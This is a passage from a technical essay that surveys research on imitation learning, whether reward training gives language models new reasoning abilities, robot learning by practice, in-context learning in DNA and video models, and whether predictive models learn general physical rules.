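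Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give bounds on the damage. Let ε be the probability that the imitator errs in situations the expert gets into, and T the number of steps. If every step costs at most 1, ordinary imitation can cost up to T²ε more than the expert's own performance. With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps,

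T²ε = 100² × 0.01 = 100

which is as bad as getting every step wrong. If errors didn't lead to further errors, the expected number would be only

Tε = 100 × 0.01 = 1

The bound grows with the square of the task's length because an early error can spoil all the remaining steps. If no error could be corrected, about 37 of the 100 steps would go wrong on average, which is well below the bound but far more than one. Doubling the length of a task can roughly quadruple the expected number of wrong steps as long as errors are rare.

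LeCun's argument that errors multiply in language models depends on the same assumption, that a system can't recover. Ross and colleagues propose a way to teach recovery, called DAgger:

1. Train a model on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train again, and repeat.

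The model now learns how to steer back from the verge. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where u is the most a single error can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within three steps, u is about 3, and the bound in the example drops from 100 to about 3. If one error ruins the task, as when a robot drops a glass, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. In tests on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

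Practice helps in two ways. It teaches the model to recover from its mistakes, and it can prevent self-delusion, in which the model treats its own guesses as if they came from an expert's knowledge. Ortega and colleagues point out that drift and self-delusion are separate problems. A more accurate imitator makes fewer mistakes and so drifts less, but self-delusion persists no matter how accurate the imitator becomes.

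### What reward training adds to a language model

Reward training, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts, is the closest that language models come to learning by practice. If Sutton is right about experience, reward training should give models abilities that their base versions lack.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving base and reward-trained models many attempts at each problem. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

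pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (p = 0.02), it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A high pass@256 can therefore reveal an ability that a single attempt would usually miss.

The two scores can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After reward training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, it solves only A, while the base model would almost certainly solve both.

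Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with diagrams, using open models of up to 32 billion weights. The table shows how a model with seven billion weights performed during reward training on 2,000 competition problems. The held-out problems come from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Held-out problems, 1 attempt | Held-out problems, 256 attempts |
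|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A base model solved 23 of 30 mathematics competition problems at least once, and its reward-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the working on the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had correctly answered 25 of the hardest, and it had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They conclude that reward training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

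Their evidence for this is weaker when training is short. They compared six methods of reward training, and with 256 attempts the trained models scored between 67.0% and 69.7% on the held-out problems, against 69.1% for the base model. Some methods lost nothing, and the clear decline came with longer training. In one set of programming problems, the trained model also solved a problem the base model had not.

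Training on worked solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the score for every number of attempts. In these experiments, the model learned new methods of reasoning by imitating a stronger model rather than by trial and error, which is awkward for Sutton's view.

### The dispute in 2026

Other researchers have replied that reward training can create new abilities. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes models that made almost no progress for a long time in training and then suddenly began to solve the problems. The problems were program-writing puzzles and simulations of bouncing balls, and the models had 4 and 14 billion weights. The paper interprets the jump as the models discovering new procedures. In one run, further training eventually made performance collapse.

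Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, suggest how a new ability could arise from old ones. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it gets all five right with probability

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

If reward training raises the figure for each step to 70%, the probability of solving the whole problem becomes

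0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168

To test this, Wang and colleagues invented puzzles with unfamiliar rules, including a disguised version of ordinary arithmetic and one based on a Rubik's cube. They trained models with rewards on single operations only, then tested them on problems that combined two to five. After training, the models solved combinations that they had previously failed at every attempt. Their success rate on whole problems correlated with the product of their success rates on the individual steps (0.69 to 0.96). Some individual skills got worse during the training, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

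Whether a success rate of 0.0024 counts as having the ability depends on the number of attempts. A model with that rate would solve the problem about 27% of the time if given 128 attempts, the most that Wang and colleagues' definition considers. With the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues used for their hardest problems, it would succeed about 92% of the time. Wang's group could therefore describe an improvement as a new ability while Yue's group described it as better use of an old one. The choice of definition matters less for longer problems. On a 20-step problem, a base model that gets each step right 30% of the time would succeed about once in 30 billion attempts, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would succeed about once in three. The base model could already perform every step, but it would not find the full solution in any practical number of attempts.

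Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identify the point at which ordinary reward training stops working. In a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt receives a score of

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

Here r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the group's average, and σ is its standard deviation. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores about +2.65 and each failure scores about −0.38, so training makes the successful solution more likely. If all eight fail, r_i and r̄ are both zero, every attempt scores zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. (In practice, a tiny constant added to σ avoids dividing by zero.)

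Cai and colleagues gave each model 256 attempts per problem to find problems at the limit of its ability. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's written solutions to about 20 of these problems, then continued with reward training. Across five models of seven or eight billion weights, ordinary reward training lowered the average score with 256 attempts by 0.5 points, while the version with the teacher's solutions raised it by 9.8 points over the base models. A few dozen examples were enough to bring new problems within reach, but they came from a teacher. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reward training extended a model's range without such help, so they don't regard the limit as absolute.

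By 2026, the dispute is mostly about how far a model can get by combining and strengthening what it already does. The experiments used fairly small open models and modest training, whereas leading companies train for much longer and rarely publish comparisons with their base models. Researchers couldn't settle the question for the Riemann proof by sampling from a base model, because the model would have to produce 17 million correct lines.

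Both sides agree that reward training works where the base model sometimes succeeds and something can check the success. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight attempts will contain a success to learn from. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, only about one group in 125,000 will. AlphaZero could start from random play because every game of Go ends with a winner and there are at most a few hundred legal moves at a time. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could write 10^100 different answers of just 20 tokens, and practically all of them are nonsense. Yue and colleagues argue that pretraining makes success frequent enough for reward training to begin, but also keeps the model close to solutions that it already produces with high probability.

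This favours Patel's proposal to start with imitation and continue with experience. It also partly supports Sutton's view, since a base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is of little use without feedback on which attempt was right.

### Practice on a real robot

The robotics company Physical Intelligence applied the same combination to physical work in November 2025. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) started with a vision-language-action model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, then had it practise folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. Their method, RECAP, has three stages.

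1. The robot attempts the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. On some attempts, someone also takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to estimate how many steps remain until success. Each step costs 1, and a failed attempt carries a large penalty.
3. The robot model trains on all the data, including the failures, with a label that indicates whether each action improved the prospects of success. During use, it always receives the label "Advantage: positive".

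The label depends on what the researchers call the advantage of an action. If V is minus the estimated number of remaining steps, the advantage over the next N steps is

A = −N + V(after) − V(before)

If the second network estimates that 60 steps remain, and ten steps later estimates 40, the advantage is −10 − 40 + 60 = +10, because the robot made 20 steps' worth of progress in ten. If the robot had instead crumpled the shirt and the estimate had risen to 65, the advantage would have been −15. An action gets the positive label if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and human corrections always get it. The model still learns by predicting actions, as in imitation, but the labels let it distinguish good actions from bad ones.

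Practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on the harder tasks, varied laundry and espresso. The final model succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers measured on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The amount of practice was small by the standards of language models.

| Task | Practice in each of two rounds | Result |
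|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts, no human corrections | 50% more successes per hour |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections | Twice as many successes per hour, after an initial drop |
| One T-shirt, collar facing up | 600 attempts, no human corrections | 97% success |

The last task tested whether practice could stop the robot from folding a shirt with the collar facing down. The researchers laid the shirt out in a way that often led the earlier model to make this mistake, and practice alone almost eliminated it. Outside the measured tests, the robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours.

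These are large gains in reliability and speed, but they are on tasks the robot had already learned from demonstrations, so they aren't evidence of success at an unseen task. Amin and colleagues note that the robot finds new solutions only through random variation in its movements and human corrections, which is reasonable when the starting model already acts sensibly. People also have to judge the attempts and reset the scene. So, as with language models, the method needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds and someone to recognise the success.

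RECAP also falls short of the continuous learning that Sutton has in mind. After each batch of attempts, the researchers retrain the original pretrained model on all the data gathered for the task, which avoids drift from one round to the next. Physical attempts are also slow. If a robot needed as many attempts as the 100 million proofs that AlphaProof generated, and each took 200 seconds, the time limit for folding a T-shirt, one robot would take more than 600 years. Learning by physical practice would therefore require a great many robots or a good simulator, unless the model had already learned enough to need only a few hundred attempts.

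## Does in-context learning appear without language?

A robot that learns by practice needs hundreds of attempts and a new round of training, whereas in-context learning takes only a few examples in the input. Language models are good at in-context learning. One view described so far implies that they copied the ability from people's writing, so a model that has never processed text should lack it. If the ability instead comes from large-scale prediction on structured data, as another view implies, it should also appear in models of DNA or video.

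### Bursts and rare items

A minor character's name may appear in only one novel in a model's training text, but it often recurs within a few pages. The model can't have memorised who the character is, so it predicts better if it looks back at the earlier mentions. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested whether patterns like this cause a transformer to learn in context in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*.

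They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence showed eight drawings, each followed by a number that served as its label, and then a ninth drawing whose label the model had to predict. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could simply have memorised the labels. But some sequences were "bursty", meaning that the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight. In those, the model could also find the answer by looking back. (A second character appeared three times as well, so choosing the most common label wouldn't work.)

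The test used two characters the model had never seen, with one labelled 0 and the other 1 at random. The model received four labelled drawings of each character, then had to label a ninth drawing, which showed one of the two. Only the examples indicated which label was right, and a guess would be correct half the time.

The model learned in context only when its training data contained both bursts and a large number of rare characters. When 90% of the sequences were bursty, in-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800. The researchers created the largest set by rotating and mirroring the original characters. With more characters, each one appears less often and the model memorises its label more slowly. Chan and colleagues found that memorising slowed by more than the lower frequency would explain. Giving a character several possible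 labels also encouraged in-context learning, as long as the label stayed the same within a sequence. Words with several meanings behave similarly, since a text about rivers tends to use "bank" in one sense throughout.

In these experiments, models that learned well from context were poor at recalling labels from training, whereas language models can do both. The difference turned out to depend on how unequal the frequencies were. In a further experiment, the frequency of the character with rank r was proportional to

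1 / r^α

If α is 0, all characters are equally common. If α is 1, the most common character appears twice as often as the second and a hundred times as often as the hundredth. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow the pattern for α = 1. At that value, the model memorised the common characters and still learned unfamiliar ones from context. Recurrent networks of the same size, which process a sequence one item at a time, did not learn in context from the same data.

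None of these properties is unique to text. A kitchen camera might record a waffle iron only one morning a month, but in thousands of consecutive frames. Chan and colleagues mention first-person experience as another source of such data. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) also reports stronger in-context learning when artificial data contained more rare classes. These experiments used no text, but the researchers arranged the data and divided it into labelled items themselves. Natural data that nobody had arranged would be a better test.

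### A model of genomes

Evo2 is a family of models trained only to predict the next nucleotide, one of the four chemical letters of DNA (A, C, G and T). Breslow and colleagues compared it with Qwen3, a family of language models, on their 100 hidden rules for strings of eight binary digits. They used base models from both families, so neither had been through reward training. A common estimate puts the computation for training at six operations per weight per token. For the largest Evo2 model, that gives

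6 × 40 billion weights × 9.3 trillion nucleotides ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

Their own figure is 2.25 × 10^24, compared with 3.2 × 10^24 for the largest Qwen3 model tested, which has 14 billion weights.

Thirty of the rules are single operations, such as reversing the string, and 70 combine two operations. One of the combined rules flips every digit and then replaces the left half with zeros:

01011100 → 10100011 → 00000011

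The model receives only the first and last of these strings. If C stands for 0 and A for 1 in a particular trial, Evo2 receives the example as CACAAACCCCCCCCAA, with nothing between the input and the output, followed by a G to separate it from the next example. After the last example comes a new input, such as ACCACAAC, and the correct continuation is CCCCACCA. Qwen3 receives the same kind of problem in digits, with perhaps 7 for 0 and 4 for 1. With 128 examples, the largest Evo2 model got this rule right in seven of eight trials, and the largest Qwen3 model in two.

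The table shows the percentage of correct answers over all 100 rules, with eight trials per rule. The standard errors are between 2 and 4 points.

| Model | 1 example | 8 examples | 32 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo2, 1 billion weights | 13.1 | 18.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Evo2, 7 billion | 14.5 | 22.6 | 29.8 | 41.0 |
| Evo2, 40 billion | 15.0 | 21.6 | 28.9 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 13.1 | 16.4 | 20.4 | 28.5 |
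| Qwen3, 8 billion | 13.5 | 19.6 | 27.9 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 14.0 | 20.6 | 25.5 | 33.8 |

In both families, accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples. Each doubling adds 3.7 points on average for the largest Evo2 model and 2.8 for the largest Qwen3 model. The scores with one example are not very informative, because about a quarter of the correct outputs are all zeros or all ones and the models often guess those. Breslow and colleagues also compared the models with a method that always repeats the most frequent output among the examples. That method doesn't improve with more examples. The largest Evo2 model was significantly better than this method from 16 examples on, while the largest Qwen3 model was consistently significantly better only at 128.

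A model could get some of the rules right in a simpler way, by copying an output from the prompt. In the rule above, only the last four digits of the input affect the output. There are 256 strings of eight digits, so a prompt with 128 examples contains half of them, and on average seven or eight will have the same last four digits as the new input. The model could copy the output of any of these. It would still have to work out from the examples which digits matter, but it wouldn't need to learn to flip anything.

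This shortcut fails when all eight digits matter, because the new input is never among the examples. On such rules, both of the largest models were right only about 20% of the time with 128 examples. Evo2 did much better than Qwen3 on some of them. When the rule was to return the string unchanged, Evo2 was right in five of eight trials and Qwen3 in one. When the rule was to flip every digit, Evo2 was again right in five of eight and Qwen3 in none. Copying probably helps in predicting DNA, which contains many repeats, but flipping every digit requires more than copying.

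When four digits mattered, Evo2 was still right more than 40% of the time and Qwen3 less than 20%. Qwen3 was better at rules that depend on a count, such as filling the string with whichever digit is less common. It was also better at shifting the string one place to the right. Breslow and colleagues suggest that shifts were rare in Evo2's training data because cells read genes in groups of three letters, and a shift by a single letter can ruin a protein.

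The researchers do not conclude that Evo2 is better than Qwen3 at in-context learning. The prompt format was unfamiliar to Qwen3, whereas Evo2 had trained only on long strings of the same four letters. Qwen3 can easily learn to copy a string when arrows and line breaks separate the examples. Its scores also rose sharply when the prompts contained actual zeros and ones, but its training text includes exercises with binary strings, so that comparison would have been unfair to Evo2. The models also differ in design. Evo2 combines attention with convolutional layers, which process neighbouring positions together, and this works better than a plain transformer on long DNA sequences. The researchers would have preferred to compare two families with the same design, but there was no plain transformer for DNA at that scale. The rules are also very simple, with at most two operations on eight digits.

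A second experiment used a real biological task, recognizing promoters, which are stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene. The researchers gave the Evo2 model with seven billion weights human sequences of 251 letters, each followed by a code for "promoter" or "not a promoter". They changed the codes at random on every trial, so the model had to learn them from the examples. Accuracy was 48.2% with one example, 63.6% with 16 and 68.6% with 256, where guessing would give 50%. When they shuffled the codes among the 16 examples, accuracy fell to 50.2%, so the model was using the connection between sequences and codes, not just becoming familiar with the format.

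Genomes contain no human explanations, so this is good evidence that a model can learn to infer rules from examples without human language. It counts against the strong claim that language models can only have copied this ability from people. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, because a model that infers a two-step rule less than half the time is far from being able to help prove a theorem. Results are also mixed on whether scale alone would close the gap. With 128 examples, the largest Evo2 model did no better than one a sixth of its size, whereas Qwen3 improved steadily with size.

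The result also doesn't show that training on any kind of data produces in-context learning. Breslow and colleagues accept that language and genomes may share statistical properties that encourage it. A DNA motif that recurs several times in one region resembles the bursts in the Omniglot experiment, and a model trained without such repeats might never have learned to use earlier parts of a sequence.

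### Veo 3 and problems without examples

Video matters more than DNA for robots, but the evidence from video models is harder to separate from language. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, and it generated an eight-second video starting from the picture. They generated 18,384 videos across 62 tasks that they judged informally and seven on which they measured performance.

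The prompts contained no solved examples, so these results are zero-shot. In most cases the individual problem was new, but the type of task may not have been. For example, the researchers generated new mazes, but Veo 3's training videos may well have included people tracing a path through other mazes.

In the maze task, a red circle had to slide along white corridors to a green circle, and a program checked every frame for illegal moves. On mazes of five by five cells, Veo 3 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 78% of the mazes. Its predecessor Veo 2, announced five months earlier, managed 14%. If all the mazes were equally hard, a success rate of 14% per attempt would be enough to reach Veo 3's figure:

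1 − (1 − 0.14)^10 ≈ 0.78

Because some mazes are harder than others, the real average success rate per attempt is probably somewhat higher. That is still far from reliable, and practical use would also require a way to pick out the successful attempt.

In the symmetry task, the picture showed a grid with a coloured pattern on the left half, and Veo 3 had to complete the mirror image on the right with no wrong cells. The researchers tried ten wordings of the instruction, with one attempt per pattern. With the best wording, Veo 3 solved 48% of recognisable shapes, such as letters, and 68% of random patterns. The lowest scores for any wording were 8% and 4%, respectively.

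Wiedemer and colleagues also tested analogies, the task closest to inferring a rule from an example. The picture shows an object before and after a change, and the model has to apply the same change to another object. A program decided which of three possible answers the result most resembled, so guessing would score 33%. Veo 3 could transfer changes of colour and size, but scored below 33% on reflections and rotations, where it tended to use the wrong axis. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts lowered the score, which suggests a consistent bias rather than random mistakes. Veo 3 seems to have inferred the kind of change from the example but not its direction.

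A language model may have contributed to these results. The researchers used Veo 3 through a service in which a language model rewrites each instruction before it reaches the video generator. They acknowledge that this model probably solved some of the tasks, such as the small Sudoku puzzles, which the system completed in about two thirds of attempts. They also tested whether Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve the mazes, the symmetry task and a navigation task from the picture by itself. It could not do so reliably, so the rewriting model probably did not work out the paths through the mazes.

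But a rewriter can help without solving the problem. On random patterns, changing only the wording of the instruction changed Veo 3's symmetry score by 64 percentage points, so a language model that makes an instruction clearer could raise the score considerably. The check with Gemini doesn't rule this out. Researchers could measure the effect by running the same prompts with and without the rewriter.

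### Solved examples for video models

In November 2026, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, gave two newer video models solved examples. The models were Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, and the researchers did not retrain or modify either one. They also wanted at least one task that the models could not have met in training, so they invented a way of scrambling colours. A pixel's colour consists of a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and the rule replaces (r, g, b) with

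r_new = 255 − b
g_new = g
b_new = (r + 128) mod 256

"Mod 256" means that values above 255 start again from 0. A patch of grass with the values (60, 140, 40) becomes (215, 140, 188), which is pink.

The model had to apply this rule to a new photograph. The researchers measured the squared error of its output as a percentage of the error for the unchanged photograph. The prompt always stated the rule in words, but without examples Omni's error was still around 100%, about as bad as leaving the photograph unchanged.

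A video model can receive examples as separate files, tiles in one large picture or consecutive parts of a single video, and it can respond by editing a clip, extending it, filling in a marked area or generating a new one. Hochlehnert and colleagues tried 32 such formats. For photographs, one example reduced Omni's error in 31 of them. Four examples reduced the error more than one did in 28 formats for photographs and in 20 for video clips.

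In the main version of the experiment, they gave Omni up to ten examples and fitted the error to

error(k) = c · k^β

where k is the number of examples and c and β are constants. Each doubling of k reduced the error by about 6%, so going from one example to eight would reduce it by about 17%. That is a steady but slow improvement. Examples didn't help Omni turn photographs grey, presumably because it could already do so from the instruction.

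It is less clear that Omni inferred the rule. An example showing only a scrambled photograph helped almost as much as one showing the same photograph before and after scrambling. A scrambled photograph alone shows what kind of picture the output should be, with pink grass, for example, but not which colour turned into which. A model could use it to carry out the written instruction or just to imitate the colours. Hochlehnert and colleagues make a related distinction between recognising a task and learning it. They attribute much of the gain from the first example to recognition and treat the slower gains after it as a sign of learning, but say that such trends alone cannot separate the two.

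### What the examples taught

The researchers then tested both models on four standard computer vision tasks. In one, segmentation, the model colours in certain objects and follows them through a clip. The example was the correct colouring of the clip's first frame, so it mainly served to identify the objects. Repeating that colouring for every frame would give an error of 77.3%. Both models had lower errors, so they did track the objects.

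| Task and measure | Model | No examples | With examples | Specialist models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, error | Omni 1.1 | 83.2% | 61.8% (one) | about 9–11% |
| Segmentation, error | Seedance 2.5 | 83.5% | 50.8% (one) | about 9–11% |
| Marking the joints of a moving person, joints missed | Omni 1.1 | 62% | 49% (five) | under 10% |
| Direction that surfaces face, average error | Omni 1.1 | 55.3° | 46.1° (five) | about 13–25° |
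| Direction that surfaces face, average error | Seedance 2.5 | 60.9° | 49.3° (five) | about 13–25° |

The specialist figures for joints and surfaces come from other tests, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. Hochlehnert and colleagues say the video models do not yet rival systems built for these tasks. On the fourth task, estimating how far away things are, examples helped only a little.

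The surface task shows how much of the benefit of examples can come from learning a convention. The model has to paint each surface in a colour that represents its direction, but the instruction doesn't specify which colour stands for which direction. Without examples, Omni's average error was 72.4°. It fell to 55.3°, the figure in the table, after the researchers rotated all its answers in a clip together to match the correct convention as well as possible. One example reduced this corrected error to 47.0°, so Omni learned more from it than the colour code. Four more examples had almost no further effect on Omni, but Seedance's corrected error kept falling as it received more.

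Four other tasks required something closer to reasoning. In one, the model had to continue a cellular automaton on a 9-by-16 grid for seven steps. Under one of the five rules, a white cell turns blue if exactly one of its four neighbours is blue, and blue cells stay blue. The prompt stated the rule here too, and Omni's error still fell gradually with more examples. On 9-by-9 mazes rendered as realistic aerial pictures of hedges, Omni did significantly better with five examples than with none. On 50 visual puzzles, its error fell only slightly, and the uncertainty ranges for zero and five examples overlapped.

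More examples sometimes made the results worse. In a task where the model had to predict which of three containers a rolling ball would land in, the error was lowest with two or three examples and rose with more. Seedance's error on cellular automata was lowest with one example. The models sometimes put parts of one example's scene into another. The format may also have hurt the results in the mazes and the ball task, where the examples and the problem shared one picture of 1280 by 720 pixels. With five examples, each scene had only about 427 by 360 pixels, so the model had less detail to work with.

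A correct answer didn't always mean the model had learned the physics in the examples. In one case, Omni put the ball in the right container, but the ball moved at quite a different speed than in the simulation. The researchers conclude that the model had not fully inferred the physical properties.

These results show that examples can improve the output of unmodified video models on a range of problems. Two companies developed the models independently, so the effect is less likely to come from a peculiarity of one system. But the video results are weaker evidence than the DNA experiment that a model can infer an unknown rule, because the prompt often supplied the rule and a single example often gave most of the benefit.

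### Separating video from language

Omni and Seedance follow written instructions, so they must have learned from video paired with text. The same is true of Veo 3, and a language model also rewrites its prompts. Any of these models could have acquired in-context learning from language and then applied it to pictures. Hochlehnert and colleagues list as an open question whether a model trained only on video would learn in context. Of the large-scale results discussed here, only the one on DNA involves no language.

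They ran one test without a text prompt, on a small open video model called Wan 2.1. They showed it the end of a clip, such as a glass falling, and three continuations of the same event filmed from different angles. The model gave the best score to the continuation whose camera angle matched the clip in 197 of 198 cases. This counts as in-context learning only in a very broad sense, since a model can choose correctly by matching the background. And Wan 2.1 is a text-to-video model, so it too had learned from text descriptions.

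A clean test would use a video model trained from scratch with no captions, speech or components from a language model, and would present the examples as video. The model might see a photograph followed by a version transformed by a hidden rule, then more such pairs from unrelated scenes, until it had to apply the same rule to a new photograph. The scenes have to be unrelated so that the model can't succeed just by continuing a scene. Breslow and colleagues identified this problem in an earlier claim of in-context learning in vision, where the prompts were long runs of consecutive frames.

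Researchers could offer the model several candidate pictures, as with Wan 2.1, and record which one it rates most likely, so it wouldn't have to generate a perfect picture itself. Each candidate would be produced by a different rule, and the correct rule would be chosen at random for every trial and never stated. Researchers should also repeat the test with each photograph paired with the transformed version of another one. If the model did just as well with these mismatched pairs, it would only be imitating the look of the outputs, as Omni may have done with the scrambled colours.

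The most useful comparison would be a second model of the same design, trained on the same videos with captions. If only the captioned model could infer the rules, language would be providing something that video lacks. If both could, captions would be unnecessary, and the next step would be to find out which features of video are needed. One test would be to train a third model on the same footage, cut into short clips and shuffled so that an object rarely reappears soon after it first appears. The Omniglot experiments suggest that this model would learn to recognise common objects but not to learn from examples in its context.

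## Do predictors learn general rules or only local patterns?

A model could learn rules during training as well as infer them from its input. For example, it could learn that a ball rolling without friction keeps its speed. Low error on familiar cases doesn't show that it has learned the rule, because it may only be matching each case to similar ones in its training data.

Suppose a ball is at positions 3, 6 and 9 in three successive frames. If its speed is constant, the next position is

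x_{t+1} = 2x_t − x_{t−1} = 2 × 9 − 6 = 12

A network that matches cases would copy the motion from a training clip of a ball with a similar speed. If the clips cover speeds from 2.5 to 4 units per frame in small steps, the network might predict 12.01 instead of 12, so tests in that range would hardly distinguish it from one that learned the rule. A test with a slower ball, at positions 1, 2 and 3 in successive frames, would distinguish them. The rule predicts 4 for the next position, whereas copying the slowest clip adds 2.5 units and predicts 5.5.

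### Balls and collisions

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues tested video generators on simulated clips of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a thrown ball falling. The generators had 22 million to 456 million weights and received no text. Each was given the first three frames of a clip and generated the rest, and a program then measured the error in the balls' velocities.

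A model with 310 million weights, trained on three million videos of a ball moving at constant speed, had an error of 0.012 on new clips with familiar speeds and sizes. That is almost perfect, since the program measured an error of 0.010 even on the true videos. When speeds and sizes were outside the trained range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data didn't reliably help. A medium-sized model's error outside the range was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after three million.

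The results were better when the objects were familiar and only their combination was new. Kang and colleagues used eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and balls, and put four in each scene, which gives 70 combinations. They kept ten of these for testing. People judged whether the generated videos looked physically plausible.

| Combinations in training | Weights | Implausible videos, trained combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
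|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 456 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 456 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 456 million | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 90 million | 3% | 24% |

The number of videos grew from 600,000 to six million along with the number of combinations, so the table doesn't completely separate the effects of variety and quantity. But all the models trained for the same number of steps, and Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to variety.

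They also left gaps in the training data. When a model had seen only very slow and very fast balls, it made medium-speed balls drift towards one of the trained speeds. With a narrower gap, it mostly got the speed right. In collisions, errors stayed low for combinations of speeds between the trained ones and rose sharply outside them.

The mistakes outside the training range suggest that the models were matching each new clip to a similar training clip. One model, trained on balls moving from left to right at speeds of 2.5 to 4, made slower balls go too fast. A second model, also trained on mirror images of those clips, sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction, presumably because the closest match was a clip of a ball moving the other way. To find out which features the models matched on, the researchers trained one on red balls and blue squares and then showed it a red square or a blue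 ball. In all 1,400 tests, the model kept the object's colour but changed its shape. In similar tests with other pairs of features, colour mattered most, followed by size, velocity and then shape.

These models were small, and their training data covered a very narrow range of situations. The data was consistent with a law that holds only for speeds between 2.5 and 4, so their failure to learn a more general one is unsurprising. Internet video covers a far wider range of speeds and objects, and many everyday scenes will fall between examples in the training data of a generator that uses it. The results are better evidence about how such models generalise than about how often a modern one will fail. Some failures also came from limited resolution rather than missing laws, because whether a ball fits through a gap can depend on a difference of less than a pixel, which the model can't detect.

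### Planets without gravity

A network that predicts tokens can have the same problem. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens representing the coordinates of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, by treating them as ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that applies to other problems too. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had learned Newton's more general rule.

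They developed a test called an inductive bias probe, which examines what a model assumes when it has few data to go on.

1. Choose a theory of the world that assigns a state to every input. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. For a board game, it is the position on the board.
2. Invent a small set of examples in which the output depends only on the state.
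3. Train a copy of the model on these examples and record its outputs for new inputs.
4. Repeat this with many invented sets (they used 100 sets of 100 examples).
5. Compare the outputs. If the model relies on the state, inputs with the same state should get the same output every time, and inputs with different states should often get different ones.

Two orbital states are rarely identical, so they compared the model with a reference predictor that received the true state. The model often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar states.

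They then trained it to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G · m_1 · m_2 / r²

where m_1 and m_2 are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas found that, in one sample of solar systems, cos(cos(2.19 · m_1)) described them best. That formula is nonsense, and the distance doesn't even appear in it. Four other samples gave four other wrong formulas. When the researchers did the same with a predictor that received the true state, the program recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

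For comparison, Vafa and colleagues also tested the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the leading models of mid-2025. They could not retrain these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. In each prompt, they listed 450 positions of a planet with the sun at the origin, gave the force at ten of them, and asked for the rest. They did not tell the models that the numbers were forces.

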